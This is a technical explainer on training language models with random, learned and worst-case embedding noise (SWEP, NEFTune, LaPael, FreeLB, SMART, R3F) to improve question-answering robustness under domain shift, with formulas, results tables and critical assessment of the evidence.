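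The noise network takes the encoder's output as input because a word's importance depends on its context. For example, a year matters to a question about when something happened but may not to one about who did it. The noise network's training signal stops before the encoder pass that produced $h_t$, because the network's poor early predictions could disturb the encoder. SWEP adds fewer than 2 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million, and fine-tuning takes less than four hours on one graphics card.

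### The objective

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the question-answering model and $\phi$ those of the noise network, and let $x$ include both question and passage. Training maximizes

$$\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb E_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]-\beta\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z_t\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mathbf 1,\alpha I)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the log probability of the correct answer for the original input. The expectation is the same quantity for the perturbed input, averaged over the noise distribution $q_\phi$. The program estimates this average from its random draw.

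Maximizing the expectation trains both the noise network and the model. The noise network learns to avoid changes that make the correct answer less likely, which should preserve the information the question depends on. With this objective alone, however, the network could learn to add no noise.

The last term prevents this. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the predicted noise with a fixed prior, a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. For one entry with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is

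$$\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}+\frac{(\mu-1)^2}{\alpha}-1+\ln\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so about two thirds of the factors drawn from the prior lie between 0.68 and 1.32. The divergence is zero if the predicted noise matches the prior. If the mean stays at 1, the divergence is 0.70 at a variance of 0.01 and 2.95 at a variance of 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this penalty counts relative to the likelihood of the answer.

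### The connection with dropout

Dropout is an older way of adding noise, and developers use it in most neural networks. During training, it sets each number in a layer to zero with a small probability and divides the remaining numbers by the probability $p$ of keeping them. Each number is therefore multiplied by either 0 or $1/p$. The average factor is 1 and its variance is

$$p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2}-1=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

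Gaussian dropout replaces these two values with a draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. If $p$ is 0.9, the variance is 0.11, close to SWEP's prior. Write $\tilde z$ for a draw from that prior. SWEP's noise for one entry is then

$$z=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\alpha}\,\tilde z+\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\alpha}\Big)$$

SWEP thus amounts to Gaussian dropout with a scale and shift that depend on the input. If the noise network predicts a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation half that of the prior, a dropout factor of 0.8 becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.1.

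Random noise of this kind makes a model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. For small $\alpha$, a second-order approximation of the average loss under Gaussian dropout is

$$\mathbb E\,\ell(e\odot\tilde z)\approx\ell(e)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i e_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial e_i^2}$$

The extra term penalizes a loss that curves upwards around the training example. In a related result, Christopher Bishop proved in 1995 that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to adding a penalty on the derivatives of the model's output. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to motivate a different method. A smoother model may do better on unfamiliar text, but the smoothing happens around SQuAD's sentences, and an Amazon review can be much farther from them than the noise reaches.

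### Results on five new test sets

Lee and colleagues trained models on SQuAD alone and tested them on SQuAD, the four SQuAD-Shifts sets and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives F1 for BERT-base:

| Training | SQuAD | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | BioASQ | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.62 | 87.02 | 86.54 | 59.77 | 76.97 | 75.38 |
| Word dropout | 88.21 | 87.30 | 85.99 | 58.93 | 77.96 | 75.71 |
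| Standard dropout on embeddings | 88.76 | 87.40 | 86.35 | 59.33 | 77.25 | 75.85 |
| Gaussian dropout on embeddings | 88.78 | 87.23 | 86.35 | 61.37 | 77.73 | 75.98 |
| Adversarial (worst-case) noise | 88.71 | 88.38 | 86.53 | 60.30 | 77.61 | 75.83 |
| SSMBA | 86.53 | 85.26 | 83.98 | 54.49 | 73.50 | 71.81 |
| Noise from SWEP's prior | 89.04 | 87.83 | 86.81 | 60.80 | 78.16 | 76.22 |
| SWEP | 89.43 | 88.28 | 86.92 | 61.72 | 78.45 | 76.84 |

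SWEP scored highest on every set except the new Wikipedia one, where adversarial noise scored 0.1 points higher. Its gains over ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 0.38 points on the *New York Times* set to 1.95 on BioASQ.

SSMBA, which masks words and uses a language model to fill them in, did worst. It supplied 426,266 altered examples, nearly five times the original training data, yet F1 fell by 2.1 points on SQuAD and 5.3 on BioASQ. Lee and colleagues attribute this to edits that left some questions unanswerable. With ELECTRA-small, another pretrained model, however, SSMBA raised the SQuAD score almost as much as SWEP did, but lowered the BioASQ score by a point.

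Word dropout sets the whole embedding of a random word to zero, so it can remove evidence. It raised F1 by one point on Reddit and lowered it by 0.8 points on BioASQ. Zeroing scattered elements within an embedding had little effect. BERT already applies dropout inside the network during standard fine-tuning, which may be why adding more to the embeddings helped little.

A version of SWEP without the noise network, which draws noise directly from the prior, shows how much the learning contributes. Like SWEP, it trains on both original and perturbed inputs. Averaged over the five new test sets, it improved BERT by 0.83 points, compared with 1.31 for SWEP, so untrained noise provided nearly two thirds of the benefit. On Reddit, it provided 1.19 of the 1.48 points.

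For the other two models, SWEP changed F1 as follows:

| Test set | BERT-base | ELECTRA-small | T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | +0.81 | +0.94 | +0.01 |
| Wikipedia | +1.26 | +0.90 | +0.18 |
| *New York Times* | +0.38 | +1.25 | +0.93 |
| BioASQ | +1.95 | +1.40 | +1.62 |
| Reddit | +1.48 | +1.64 | −0.32 |
| Amazon | +1.46 | +2.00 | +0.04 |

T5-small, the only generative model in the test, gained about half a point on average across the new domains, mostly from BioASQ. Its score barely changed on SQuAD, Wikipedia or Amazon, and fell on Reddit. Most other kinds of noise were worse for T5. Adversarial noise, for instance, lowered its score on all six test sets, by 1.0 to 2.1 points. Learning the noise may therefore do more to avoid harming this model than to make it more robust.

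Even the consistent gains on BioASQ are uncertain, because the set has only 1,504 questions. BERT's EM there rose from 45.3 to 47.3, or 29 more correct answers. Each score has a 95% margin of sampling error of about ±2.5 points, though the margin on the difference could be smaller because both models answered the same questions.

Lee and colleagues also compared SWEP with adding new questions, using 240,422 question-answer pairs that a program called Info-HCVAE had generated from unlabelled paragraphs. BERT fine-tuned on these pairs and then on SQuAD scored lower than a model trained with SWEP on SQuAD alone, and combining the two methods worked better than either. The test questions came from SQuAD's own development data, so the experiment measured in-distribution accuracy and gives little evidence about which method helps more on new domains. SWEP also helped when human-written data were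 scarce, raising EM and F1 by about a point with 10% of SQuAD's training questions.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which parts were responsible, Lee and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time in ELECTRA-small. The table shows F1:

| Version | BioASQ | *New York Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.32 | 82.93 | 72.06 |
| Noise from the prior | 54.19 | 83.47 | 73.11 |
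| Full SWEP | 55.72 | 84.18 | 74.97 |
| Noise added instead of multiplied | 55.15 | 83.10 | 73.53 |
| Mean fixed at 1 | 54.29 | 83.68 | 73.65 |
| Variance fixed at 1 | 54.74 | 82.79 | 72.80 |
| No random draw | 54.38 | 83.60 | 73.31 |
| No KL term | 54.65 | 82.66 | 72.74 |
| No training on original inputs | 53.80 | 82.88 | 72.59 |

Every change lowered all three scores. Dropping the original inputs lowered them the most overall, presumably because the model then never trained on embeddings like those it receives at test time. Without the KL term, nothing keeps the noise near the prior, and on newspaper text the model did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

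The version without a random draw multiplies each embedding by the predicted mean, so the change is always the same for a given state of the network. It still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.25 points on Amazon. Some of SWEP's benefit may therefore come from training on a rescaled second copy of each example rather than from the randomness.

SWEP's F1 score on Amazon is 74.97 here but 74.06 in the paper's main results. The EM score is 60.89 in both places, so one of the F1 figures is probably a misprint. If the lower one is right, the full method's lead over the version with a fixed mean shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.4.

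Lee and colleagues also checked whether the noise turned words into other words by finding the best match in the vocabulary for each perturbed embedding. Adversarial noise changed about 20% of words, while SWEP changed almost none after the earliest stage of training. SWEP also moved rare words farther than common ones. Rare words have more space around them in BERT's embeddings, so they can move farther before they resemble another word. To make the differences in distance larger, the researchers reduced $\beta$ to zero by the second epoch for this measurement, so the distances do not exactly describe the noise in the main experiments.

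In one example, the noise changed the words "professor jerome green" least, and they looked like an answer. Adding less noise to such words helps keep the label correct, but a model might learn that answers tend to be the least noisy words in a passage. Training on the original inputs as well limits this risk, because they contain no noise.

### How much of the gain is robustness

SWEP raised BERT's score on SQuAD as well as on new text, so its gains on new text are not all effective robustness. If $b$ is the slope of the trend line that Miller and colleagues fitted for a test set, the change in effective robustness is

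$$\Delta\rho=\Delta\text{score}_{\text{out}}-b\,\Delta\text{score}_{\text{in}}$$

The intercept of the line cancels out. For BERT, $\Delta\text{score}_{\text{in}}$ is 0.81:

| Test set | Slope | Predicted gain | Observed gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.26 | +0.51 |
| *New York Times* | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.38 | −0.45 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.96 | 1.48 | +0.52 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.46 | +0.36 |

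The average observed gain is 1.15 points, of which the trend predicts 0.91. The remaining 0.24 points may be a gain in robustness. The gap between SQuAD and Amazon narrowed from 13.24 points to 12.59, and the trend accounts for almost half of that narrowing.

The same calculation gives an average difference of 0.39 points for ELECTRA-small, using the lower Amazon score, and 0.20 for T5-small. T5's average depends on the *New York Times* set, where the difference was 0.92. On Reddit it was −0.33. On the probit scale, BERT's advantage on Amazon falls from 0.36 to about 0.2 points.

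The slopes in these estimates come from lines that Miller and colleagues fitted to leaderboard models scored on SQuAD's hidden test set, whereas Lee and colleagues used the public development set. A line fitted to ordinary BERT, ELECTRA and T5 models of various sizes would be a better baseline. There is also no line for BioASQ, where BERT gained most. All three models tested are small by current standards, and larger ones might benefit less from the noise.

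A more serious problem is that Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs, only one score for each model and method. The random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the answer layer, and on unfamiliar text it can change a score by more than any difference in the table. They released their code, but independent replications that would settle whether the differences are due to the seed are hard to find.

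### A related method tested over several runs

Experiments by Hua and colleagues give an idea of how large that variation is. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SQuAD with five seeds and tested it on six datasets it had not been trained on, taken from MRQA, a 2019 contest on generalization in question answering. With ordinary fine-tuning, F1 on SQuAD had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. The best of the five runs scored 3.5 points above their average on TextbookQA, a set of questions from school science books, and 0.7 points above it on BioASQ. If BERT-base behaves similarly, SWEP's gain on SQuAD is probably real, but some of its gains on new domains could be due to chance.

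Their method, Layer-wise Noise Stability Regularization, also adds random noise to word embeddings. It does not ask the model to predict the answer from the noisy input, however. It penalizes the distance between the clean and noisy outputs of each layer $r$:

$$\sum_r\lambda_r\,\big\|f_r(x)-f_r(x+\varepsilon)\big\|^2$$

Here $f_r$ is the output of layer $r$, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\lambda_r$ is a weight. The penalty uses no labels. A second version restricts the noise to directions from a word towards its ten or so nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Most random directions lead to points that resemble no word, so this restriction should produce more realistic changes.

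The table shows average F1 over the five runs:

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random directions | Directions towards neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 94.26 | 94.43 | 94.56 |
| DROP | 57.63 | 58.79 | 58.13 |
| DuoRC | 61.83 | 61.99 | 62.42 |
| RE | 88.02 | 88.23 | 88.26 |
| RACE | 52.48 | 52.95 | 52.82 |
| TextbookQA | 51.86 | 52.90 | 53.64 |
| BioASQ | 65.58 | 66.40 | 67.01 |

Both versions improved the average score on each of the six unfamiliar datasets, by 0.6 and 0.8 points overall. This consistency is some evidence that they help, although the gains on individual datasets are small compared with the variation between runs. On TextbookQA, for example, the best ordinary run scored 55.3, higher than the best run with random directions.

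Hua and colleagues also tested noise without the penalty on text classification, using 25 seeds. On RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large's average accuracy rose from 70.1 to 70.6 with noise alone and to 73.3 with the penalty added. Untrained noise alone therefore helped little here, just as Gaussian dropout helped little in most of Lee and colleagues' tests.

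### Random noise in large language models

Later researchers applied noise to much larger generative models, mostly to improve their replies to general requests. The best-known method, *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has no noise network. For an input of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, it draws every noise value uniformly between −1 and 1, multiplies it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$ and adds it to the embedding. The strength $\alpha$ is a chosen value between 5 and 15, unrelated to SWEP's prior. The noise vector for the whole input has length about $\alpha/\sqrt3$ regardless of the input's size, so each word in a long passage receives less noise than a word in a short question. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each and a strength of 5, no number changes by more than 0.0035.

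Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of requests and responses, and GPT-4 compared its replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise during training raised the share that GPT-4 preferred from 29.8% to 64.7%. Scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The average reply also grew from 375 characters to 1,062, but length alone did not explain the preference. When the researchers forced a model trained without noise to write equally long replies, it won 38.6% of comparisons, against 62.0% for the model trained with noise.

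Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation for the effect of noise, but they suggest that it keeps a model from copying the wording and length of its fine-tuning data, so that the model draws more on what it learned in pretraining. With noise, their model fitted its training data less closely and had a slightly lower loss on another set of requests. In question answering, however, longer replies can lower F1.

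In *SymNoise*, Yadav and Singh (2023) modified the method by training on two copies of each input, adding noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. This raised the share of preferred replies to 69.0%, while multiple-choice scores again changed little. *HyPe* (2022) had added random noise to the input of every layer during fine-tuning.

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) chose layers by how much noise disturbed them, then trained models to give similar outputs with and without noise. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best settings raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 25.4% to 27.8% and a small Qwen model from 26.9% to 28.4%. These gains are weak evidence, because guessing among GPQA's four choices would score about 25% and the researchers picked these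 settings from several.

*Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) uses noise when training a model to find names, dates and amounts in financial text. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) appends random embeddings to the input at inference, without changing how the model is trained.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on SWEP, ran the most direct test of NEFTune on question answering in *Latent Paraphrasing*. They fine-tuned language models on documents, then asked about facts in them without showing the documents again. This measures how well a model absorbs new facts, not how well it reads an unfamiliar passage. With Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Llama 2, NEFTune raised F1 over ordinary fine-tuning by 0.9 to 4.2 points on four sets of ordinary documents. On one-sentence documents written for the test, the results depended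 on the model. For a Mistral model, NEFTune lowered F1 from 64.7 to 59.7 on questions from SQuAD but raised it from 75.5 to 77.3 on questions about news.

Kang and colleagues' own method, LaPael, learns its noise, as SWEP does, but it learns from reworded sentences. A language model first rewrites each training sentence in ten ways. Small noise networks in five early layers then learn to change the model's internal representations much as those rewordings would. They also learn to leave names and other key words mostly unchanged. Once trained, they can perturb new documents without further rewriting. This brings the noise closer to differences that occur in real text, which is an advantage by Gao and colleagues' argument.

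The table shows Vicuna's F1 after fine-tuning on ordinary documents:

| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | NEFTune | LaPael |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 29.7 | 31.1 | 34.7 |
| StreamingQA (news) | 32.9 | 33.9 | 35.3 |
| Films of 2024 | 28.8 | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| US events of 2024 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 46.5 |

The learned noise also transferred to other subjects. Noise networks trained on sentences from SQuAD's domain helped Vicuna learn one-sentence medical facts. Its F1 was 68.0, compared with 62.1 with NEFTune. As in SWEP, multiplying the embeddings by learned noise worked better than adding it, by 10 points on the news questions.

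Fine-tuning on new facts made the model forget some old ones. Its EM on questions about where well-known people were born fell from 59.0 to between 33.5 and 52.2, depending on the method, and methods that taught new facts better often caused more forgetting. Searching for a relevant document and giving it to the model avoided the need to store the new facts. On questions about the events of 2024, this approach scored 55.7 F1, 9 points more than LaPael.

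## Worst-case noise found with gradients

SWEP chooses its noise at random, so much of it has little effect on the model. Adversarial training instead calculates the small change to the word embeddings that would raise the loss most, and trains the model on the changed embeddings. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers from attackers who alter pixels. It usually lowers those classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 15% on ImageNet, but often improves language models' accuracy on unaltered text. The improvement may not extend to text from other sources, because the noise stays close to the training examples.

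### The objective and a single step

Let $e$ be the word embeddings of a question and its passage, $y$ the answer, and $\delta$ the noise. Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(e,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(\theta;e+\delta,y)$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that noise of length $\epsilon$ or less can cause, and the outer minimum means that the model is trained to keep that loss low. The length $\|\delta\|$ is calculated over all the numbers in the noise as one long vector. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add noise to embeddings instead of replacing words because no program can reliably replace words without changing the correct label. They assume that a small enough change to the embeddings doesn't change the meaning of the text.

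Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so programs approximate it in steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embeddings, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Divide $g$ by its length and multiply it by a step size $\alpha$.
3. Add the result to the current noise.
4. If the noise is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$. This is called projection.

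Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the noise starts at zero, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the gradient is (1.2, −1.6), its length is 2, so the scaled step is 0.3 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.18, −0.24). If the gradient there is (2, 0), the second step adds (0.3, 0) and the noise becomes (0.48, −0.24). Its length is 0.537, which is more than $\epsilon$, so projection multiplies it by 0.5/0.537 to give (0.447, −0.224).

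A faster version takes a single step of the full length, 0.5, in the direction of the gradient. In this example the step is 0.5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.3, −0.4). The gradient has length 2, so if the loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about 0.5 × 2 = 1. In a real model, random noise of the same length would raise the loss far less, because a random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along the gradient. For a single BERT embedding of 768 numbers, that is about 1/28.

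### A test on reading comprehension

Yang, Cui and colleagues applied the one-step version to BERT in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019). They trained on each original input and its perturbed copy with equal weight. They set the length of the noise to 1% of the length of the embeddings for SQuAD and 0.1% for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams in Chinese schools.

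| Test | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | BERT-base | 88.7 | 90.2 |
| SQuAD, F1 | BERT-large | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | BERT-base | 76.9 | 78.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | BERT-large | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| RACE, accuracy | BERT-base | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| RACE, accuracy | BERT-large | 70.5 | 72.4 |

The gains are consistent, although the SQuAD 2.0 scores are the best of three runs. The gains seem to depend on the method's details, since Lee and colleagues' version of adversarial noise raised BERT-base's SQuAD score by only 0.1.

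All these scores are in-distribution. Yang and colleagues also ran Jia and Liang's distractor tests on their best BERT-large model, which was trained with both this noise and a related kind that needs no labels. F1 rose from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent, from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent, and from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary SQuAD questions. These gains closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score on ordinary questions, but only 6.4% on AddSent and 4.8% on AddOneSent. The researchers conclude that the higher distractor scores come largely from better general performance, and that adversarial training does little to defend against distractors.

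The trend fitted by Miller and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. Its slope of 1.51 means that one more point on SQuAD predicts about 1.5 more on AddSent, which leaves one point of the AddSent gain unexplained. That point is within the sampling error, which is about ±3 points for AddSent's 1,000 questions. By contrast, training on varied distractor sentences raised the AddSent score of Wang and Bansal's model by more than 34 points. Small changes to existing embeddings do not resemble a distractor, which adds a whole sentence.

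A more promising result is that adversarial training helped more on text with many rare words. Yang and colleagues counted the 10,000 least frequent words in the training data as rare, and grouped SQuAD 2.0 questions by the share of rare words in the question and passage. Averaged over three models, adversarial training raised F1 by 0.9 points where rare words made up less than 1% of the text and by 2.2 points where they made up more than 5%. They suggest that the noise refines embeddings that ordinary training has adjusted too little. This could also help with text from a new domain, which contains many unfamiliar words, but the test passages still came from Wikipedia.

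Virtual adversarial training needs no labels, because it uses the noise that most alters the model's predictions, whatever the correct answer is. On SQuAD it worked as well as ordinary adversarial training. When the noise was applied only to unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, alongside the usual training on SQuAD's answers, BERT-base still improved from 88.7 to 89.9. A developer could use the same method on unlabelled reviews or medical reports as a form of domain adaptation.

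### FreeLB, SMART and R3F

FreeLB changes how many steps the program takes and what it does with them. Ordinary multi-step adversarial training uses the intermediate points only to find the final noise. Yet the calculation that gives the gradient for the noise also gives the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps these parameter gradients, averages them over all $K$ steps and then updates the model once. It therefore trains on

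$$\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ell(\theta;e+\delta_t,y)$$

where $\delta_0$ is random and each later $\delta_t$ comes from one more gradient step. With three steps, a batch of 32 examples acts like a batch of 96. Zhu and colleagues also keep the same dropout pattern throughout, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network. On RTE, the small inference dataset, this raised the gain over ordinary fine-tuning from 1.5 points to 2.5.

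SMART replaces the loss on perturbed inputs with a penalty on changes in the model's predictions. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, use the label-free idea behind virtual adversarial training and minimize

$$\ell(\theta;e,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{e+\delta}\,\|\,p_e)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_e\,\|\,p_{e+\delta})\Big]$$

Here $p_e$ is the model's predicted distribution for the input $e$, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. If noise moves a two-way prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), the bracket equals 0.081. The penalty does not depend on whether the favoured answer is right, so a model that relies on a shortcut incurs no penalty if noise leaves its predictions unchanged. SMART has a second penalty, which keeps the predictions after each update close to those of a running average of earlier models.

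*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduces R3F, which keeps SMART's prediction penalty but draws the noise at random instead of searching for the worst case. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, an ordinary update takes 3 units and an R3F update takes 4. FreeLB and SMART take at least 6, and 12 with three gradient steps.

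R3F, which needs less computation, did about as well as SMART. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, RoBERTa-large reached 91.1% with either method. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, it scored 70.6 with SMART and 71.2 with R3F. The comparison is rough because Aghajanyan and colleagues took the SMART scores from the SMART paper and reported the best of their own ten runs for R3F. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) nevertheless uses R3F as a baseline in place of both older methods, on the ground that R3F had outperformed them.

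If random noise works as well, the search for the worst case may contribute little to the gains. Aghajanyan and colleagues propose that these penalties help by limiting the damage fine-tuning does to general features learned in pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained only a simple output layer for each of six other tasks. R3F, or a variant that also limits how sharply the output layer can respond, did best on every task.

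They also tested a large natural shift, from English to other languages, by fine-tuning a multilingual model on English inference examples and evaluating it in 15 languages. R3F raised accuracy by 0.3 points both in English and on average across the languages, and the variant raised both figures by 0.5. The average gain was no larger than the gain in English, and accuracy in Swahili fell by more than a point with either method.

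### The case for adversarial training

Training on worst-case noise can improve accuracy on ordinary tests. FreeLB raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. It also raised RoBERTa-large from 64.4% to 65.4% on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions that the model answered using retrieved documents. These gains required no new labelled data, but they were not uniform. On CommonsenseQA, FreeLB gained 1.25 points on the development questions, but its score of 72.2% on the test questions barely exceeded the published 72.1% for ordinary RoBERTa.

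FreeLB also makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Zhu and colleagues took 2,000 gradient steps from each test input to find how much nearby noise could raise the loss. On RTE, the median increase was 0.0005 for ordinary RoBERTa-large and 0.0003 after FreeLB. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, the median increase fell from 0.010 to 0.004. The comparison covers only inputs that all the models classified correctly.

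The benefit is often largest where labelled data are scarce. SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy by 7.7 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, and by 1.1 points on MNLI, which has 393,000. But most of the RTE gain remained without the worst-case noise. SMART scored 71.2% on RTE with both the noise penalty and the penalty on large updates, and 70.8% with only the penalty on large updates. On MNLI, removing the noise penalty eliminated 0.8 of the 1.1 points.

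Jiang and colleagues also trained on very small samples of SNLI, another inference dataset. With 549 examples, BERT scored 52.5%. A BERT model first trained on several other labelled tasks scored 82.1%, and adding SMART raised this to 82.7%. Training on related labelled data therefore accounted for 29.6 of the 30.2 points gained. SMART added similarly little on SciTail, a dataset built from science questions.

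Jiang and colleagues cite results on MNLI's second development set as evidence that SMART helps with domain shift. The examples in this set come from kinds of text absent from the training data. SMART raised BERT's accuracy by 1.6 points on them and by 1.1 points on familiar kinds of text. But the set is a weak test of robustness, because ordinary BERT scored only 0.1 points lower on it than on familiar kinds of text (84.4% versus 84.5%).

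SMART's result on ANLI, the set of deliberately difficult inference questions, is stronger. After training on ANLI alone, RoBERTa-large scored 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART. But the training data contained the same kind of difficult question, so this does not test performance on an unseen domain.

### The assumption that the target is nearby

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, set out to prepare a model for new domains using data from only one. Their method looks for the worst distribution of examples near the source:

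$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Here $P_0$ is the source distribution, and $D$ is the least average cost of moving its examples to turn it into $P$. The cost of moving an example depends on how far it moves in the network's last hidden layer, and the researchers treat this distance as a rough measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing an example's label has infinite cost, so the method covers covariate shift but not concept shift.

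If the program solved this problem exactly, the average worst-case loss would be an upper limit on the model's loss in any domain within distance $\rho$. In practice, it replaces the limit with a price $\gamma$ on distance and moves each training input $x_0$ towards

$$\arg\max_x\Big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|^2\Big]$$

where $h$ is the output of the last hidden layer. It adds the new inputs to the training data, trains further, and repeats the process. A lower price allows larger changes. When the price is high, the method is roughly equivalent to penalizing the squared gradient of the loss, which again favours smooth predictions.

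Volpi and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on four other collections. Accuracy improved on house numbers from street photographs, digits on coloured backgrounds and computer-generated digits, but fell on USPS, whose scanned postal digits look much like MNIST's. They suggest that training for distant domains reduces accuracy on close ones.

This makes the choice of distance important, but in domain generalization the developer has no target data to guide it. Volpi and colleagues trained several models with different distance penalties and used the most confident one for each test image. That would be risky in question answering, where Kamath and colleagues found that models were overconfident on unfamiliar datasets. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) encourages the invented domains to differ more from the source but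 still keeps them within a set distance.

For text, the assumption that the target lies nearby is hard to defend. Yang and colleagues limited the noise to 1% of the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the embeddings. If an input has 416 tokens, their maximum for SQuAD, and all its embeddings have equal length, noise spread evenly moves each embedding by 1% of its length. Noise concentrated on one token can move its embedding by $0.01\times\sqrt{416}$, or about 20%. Even then, the embedding ends up closer to another of the same length than to its original position only if the two already had a cosine similarity above 0.92.

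Larger noise can cross that boundary, as it did for about 20% of words in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But swapping words for their neighbours in the embedding space still leaves the same question about the same Wikipedia paragraph, with the number and order of tokens unchanged. A Reddit post or a medical report differs from a Wikipedia paragraph in its topic, its vocabulary and the questions people ask about it.

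The smoothness measurements suggest that Reddit posts lie outside the allowed distance from training examples. If they lay within it, an ordinary model could do no worse on them than on the worst noise within that distance. The worst noise that Zhu and colleagues found on MRPC typically raised the loss of ordinary RoBERTa-large by 0.010, which lowers the probability of the correct label by about 1%. Changes of that size could not have caused the 14-point drop in F1 that Miller and colleagues measured on Reddit. The comparison is loose because MRPC is a classification task and the measurement left out inputs that any of the models got wrong.

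*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats small perturbations and distribution shift as separate problems and develops separate methods for them. The closest test in question answering comes from Lee and colleagues, whose adversarial baseline raised BERT's F1 by about half a point on Reddit, Amazon and BioASQ.

### When the noise strengthens a shortcut

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove this for linear regression with two groups of features. Core features determine the answer, while spurious features merely accompany them in the training data. For a model with weights $\theta$, the worst noise gives a squared error of

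$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Noise therefore does less damage when $\|\theta\|_q$ is small, and spreading the weight over more features can reduce it.

Suppose a spurious feature copies a core feature exactly in the training data. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 then makes the same predictions on clean data as a model that gives each feature a weight of 0.5. If the noise is limited by its overall length ($p=2$), the damage it can do is proportional to 1 for the first model and to $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$ for the second. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to use both features. In a new domain where the spurious feature has the opposite sign, the two halves cancel and the prediction is zero.

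If the limit applies to each number separately ($p=\infty$), as in SMART, the damage is instead proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight brings no advantage. Spreading it does help if the spurious feature has larger values. If they are three times as large, a weight of one third contributes the same amount to the output, and the noise has less effect.

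Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. These classifiers relied more on a picture's background than ordinary ones did, especially when training had limited the noise's overall length.

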